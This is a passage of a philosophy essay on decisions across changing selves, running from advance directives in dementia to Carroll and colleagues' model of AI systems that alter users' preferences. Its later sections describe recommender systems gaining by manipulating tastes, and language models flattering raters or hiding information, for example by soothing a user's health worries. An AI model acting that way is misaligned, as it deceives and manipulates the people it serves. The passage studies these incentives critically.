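The best-known dispute about such cases concerns Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. Andrew Firlik, a medical student who visited her regularly, thought her one of the happiest people he had known. She read mysteries but lost her place from day to day, painted much the same picture over and over, and loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin asks what her doctors should do if, years earlier, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she developed after dementia set in.

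Dworkin would follow the directive. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. A scholar may want to avoid ending her life in confusion for the same sort of reason she cares about her books, even though she won't notice the confusion. Dworkin argues that Margo can no longer form such a view of her life, so the view she formed while competent still stands. Treating her because she seems happy would override the only judgement she made about how her life should end.

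The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that few people who sign directives know much about what dementia is like, and they can't revise their instructions as they learn more. Many people also don't live by a plan for their whole life. She thinks doctors should give most weight to the patient in front of them, who can still suffer or enjoy her days. In her view, a policy of letting contented patients die for the sake of values they no longer hold would fail the people it was supposed to respect.

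In a 1999 article, Agnieszka Jaworska accepts that values matter more than momentary pleasures but denies that dementia removes a person's values so early. Many patients still think some things worth doing and would be ashamed to give them up, even when they can't remember last week or work out how to get what they want. One patient she discusses took pride in helping with a scientist's research and looked down on the games at his day centre. Jaworska argues that others should do the planning for patients like him, guided by the patients' present values.

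Dworkin's argument has less force than one might expect when applied to the woman's note. "Comfort before a longer life" may express a conviction about how a life should end, but it may just mean that she dislikes pain. If so, it records an experiential interest, and the best evidence about her comfort at 75 is her condition at that age. Her remark that the worst day was when her mother stopped recognising her sounds more like a critical interest. Dworkin could treat that as a reason to refuse the treatment if it threatened her ability to recognise her family, but not if it only made her forget appointments.

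Jaworska's argument favours accepting the treatment, because with only some loss of memory the woman could probably still value things and enjoy her grandchildren. But this later woman will exist only if somebody accepts the treatment. If her daughter refuses, the woman won't be there in two years to object, which makes refusal easier to live with but doesn't help to justify it.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

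In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person choose the option with the highest weighted average of the values her past, present and future selves assign to it, so that no single self has to be the authority. Suppose refusing the treatment is worth 0 to all the woman's selves, while accepting it is worth −4 to her at 60, when she wrote the note; +1 at 75, just before she lost capacity; and +6 at 77, after treatment.

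| Weights on the selves at 60, 75 and 77 | Value of accepting | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | +1 | Accept |
| 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | −0.5 | Refuse |
| 0.5, 0.5 and 0 | −1.5 | Refuse |

The last row gives no weight to the preferences of a self who will exist only if she has the treatment. One could defend this, since it seems odd for a merely possible person's preferences to help decide whether she will exist. But it also ignores how the two extra years would feel to the woman who lived them.

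Pettigrew suggests that people may give more weight to selves who have more in common with them, or to past selves who made sacrifices for a project, but he does not think that rationality alone fixes the weights. The selves may also use different scales, so one self's +6 may not express as strong a preference as another's. If the woman at 77 used bigger numbers than her other selves, and her enthusiasm was worth only +3 on their scale, equal weights would give zero.

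Someone making her own choice may welcome this freedom, since she can decide how much she cares about the person she will become. A surrogate or a machine would need a source for the weights. The woman could have written at 60 that her later self's preferences should count for more, which would have been more useful than another sentence about comfort. Without that instruction, a program's weighted average, even reported to one decimal place, would depend on its designer's opinion about how much a changed person matters.

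Giving less weight to distant selves also means that the more the treatment changed her, the less her contentment afterwards would count in its favour. Discounting someone's later contentment in this way seems harsh if an illness or a new grandchild changed them, but sensible if the change came from a machine that stood to gain from it.

### Machines that change what people want

Carroll and colleagues study that last possibility. In ordinary reinforcement learning, one fixed reward function scores everything the machine does. In their model, a person's cognitive state, θ, includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each θ has its own reward function. The machine's actions can change θ as well as the world. The model doesn't specify which θ's reward function should score each action, so the designer has to choose.

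Suppose an app can show someone a novel or a series of short clips each day for ten days. By her initial preferences, novels are worth 2 points a day and clips 1. But one day of clips changes her tastes, so from the second day clips are worth 5 to her, while novels are still worth 2. If the app scores all ten days by her initial preferences, novels get 20 points and clips get 10, so it should show novels. If it scores each day by the preferences she holds that day, novels still get 20 but clips get 1 + 9 × 5 = 46, so it does best by showing clips and changing her preferences.

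This can happen without anyone intending it. A recommendation system that learns to maximise clicks over time scores each recommendation by how the user reacts at that moment, which Carroll and colleagues consider closest to the second method. They analyse a simple class of models in which the person can change only once and can't change back. They prove that changing her always raises the system's score if it looks far enough ahead and the new preferences give a higher average score than anything possible under the old ones. In the app, looking two days ahead is enough, because clips score 6 and novels 4.

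The paper compares eight objectives a designer might choose. The table applies each to the app, assuming that without the app she would read novels and her tastes would not change.

| What scores the ten days | Novels | Clips | What the app shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her preferences at each moment | 20 | 46 | Clips | Rewards changing her |
| Her preferences at the end | 20 | 50 | Clips | Ignores every earlier objection |
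| Her preferences at the start | 20 | 10 | Novels | Can trap her in old preferences |
| The preferences she would have had without the app | 20 | 10 | Novels | Gives up on helping her improve them |
| Her preferences at each moment, with a ban on altering them | 20 | Break the ban | Novels | Often permits only inaction |
| Today's preferences, one day at a time | 2 (first day) | 1 (first day) | Novels | Overlooks later harm |
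| One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | 20 | 10 or 50 | Depends on the set | Somebody has to pick it |
| Every version of her, with none worse off than without the app | 20 for both | 10 for one, 50 for the other | Novels | Often permits only inaction |

Scoring by Alice's final preferences rewards persuasion even more, although people often judge better in hindsight. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models resembles this, because people rate an answer after reading it, so a model may get a higher rating by flattering them or hiding information. An assistant that maximised Alice's later satisfaction might soothe her worries about her health because that is easier than continuing to encourage her to eat well. She would be satisfied with a result that would have appalled her earlier.

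Initial preferences work well for the app but fail elsewhere. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences. It will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he stops believing them, it will try to convince him again. Another of their characters, adapted from Parfit, dreams of being a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he was miserable. So a system that uses someone's original preferences may still interfere with those preferences.

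If the app looked only one day ahead, it would not try to shape her future taste for clips. But some harmful influence gets results within a day. Clickbait gets a good reaction today and leaves people disillusioned with the site later, and only a system that looks further ahead can take that into account. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

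Pettigrew's weights don't settle the matter either. The initial version of her gives clips 10 points over the ten days and the changed version gives them 50, while both give novels 20. Clips therefore score higher than novels whenever the changed version has more than a quarter of the weight.

We can't tell from the figures whether the change is a bad one. If the clips were piano practice, worth 1 on the first day and 5 once she has come to love it, all the scores would stay the same, but most people would be glad that a teacher had got her started. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, where an influence can look sinister or welcome depending on the story that accompanies the same numbers. A designer who wants a machine to tell bad influence from good has to give it information about how the change happened and what kind of change it was.

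### The cost of avoiding influence

A designer could forbid the machine to alter anyone's preferences at all. That rule would also forbid the work of the piano teacher, a tutor who makes a pupil curious about chemistry, or a therapy program that helps someone stop wanting to punish himself. When Carroll and colleagues applied the rule to their examples, most of them left the machine no permitted option except doing nothing. Almost anything a useful assistant does over several years will affect what its user wants, if only because she gets used to it.

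A less drastic proposal, called unambiguous desirability, allows the machine to influence someone as long as every version of her that it could bring about rates the result at least as highly as what would have happened if the machine had done nothing. Among the courses of action that meet this condition, the machine should choose one for which no alternative is better for one version of her and at least as good for all the others.

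If the app does nothing, the woman will read novels, which both versions of her value at 20 points. Clips fail the condition because her initial version gives them only 10. If the app could find better novels, worth 3 points a day to both versions, or 30 in total, it could show her those. But the condition would also rule out the piano, however much she later enjoyed it, because her initial version gives ten days of practice only 10 points.

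The condition also depends heavily on what "doing nothing" means. If she would otherwise have spent the ten days staring at a wall, worth 0 to both versions, clips would easily meet the condition and the app would be free to change her tastes. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice. In medicine, the definition could determine the outcome. The woman at 60 can veto the treatment if doing nothing means withholding it, however glad she would be at 77. But if the treatment has already started and doing nothing means letting it continue, the woman at 77 can veto stopping it, whatever the note implies. The decision would then go to whichever version prefers the default, even though the condition is meant to protect every version of her.

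All these examples assume that the machine knows how every version of the person would rate every outcome, which no real assistant does. Carroll and colleagues think the problem is deep because even with that knowledge, the designer would still have to choose which version's preferences to follow. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other in acceptable ways without any theory of whose preferences count.

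Their model, as they acknowledge, leaves out people's preferences about being influenced, which can help here. At 62 the woman could have told an assistant to nag her about exercise, introduce her to new music and never try to talk her out of her fear of hospitals. Those instructions would distinguish the piano from the clips, which the scores can't do. But her preferences about influence might also drift over the years, perhaps with the assistant's encouragement. Suppose she talked to it every day from 60 to 75 and by the end no longer minded the thought of losing some of her memory. She might have come to that view by watching friends grow old, or the assistant might have soothed her into it because that made her easier to please. A record of what she said and chose at 75 could look the same in both cases, so her daughter would also need the earlier conversations.
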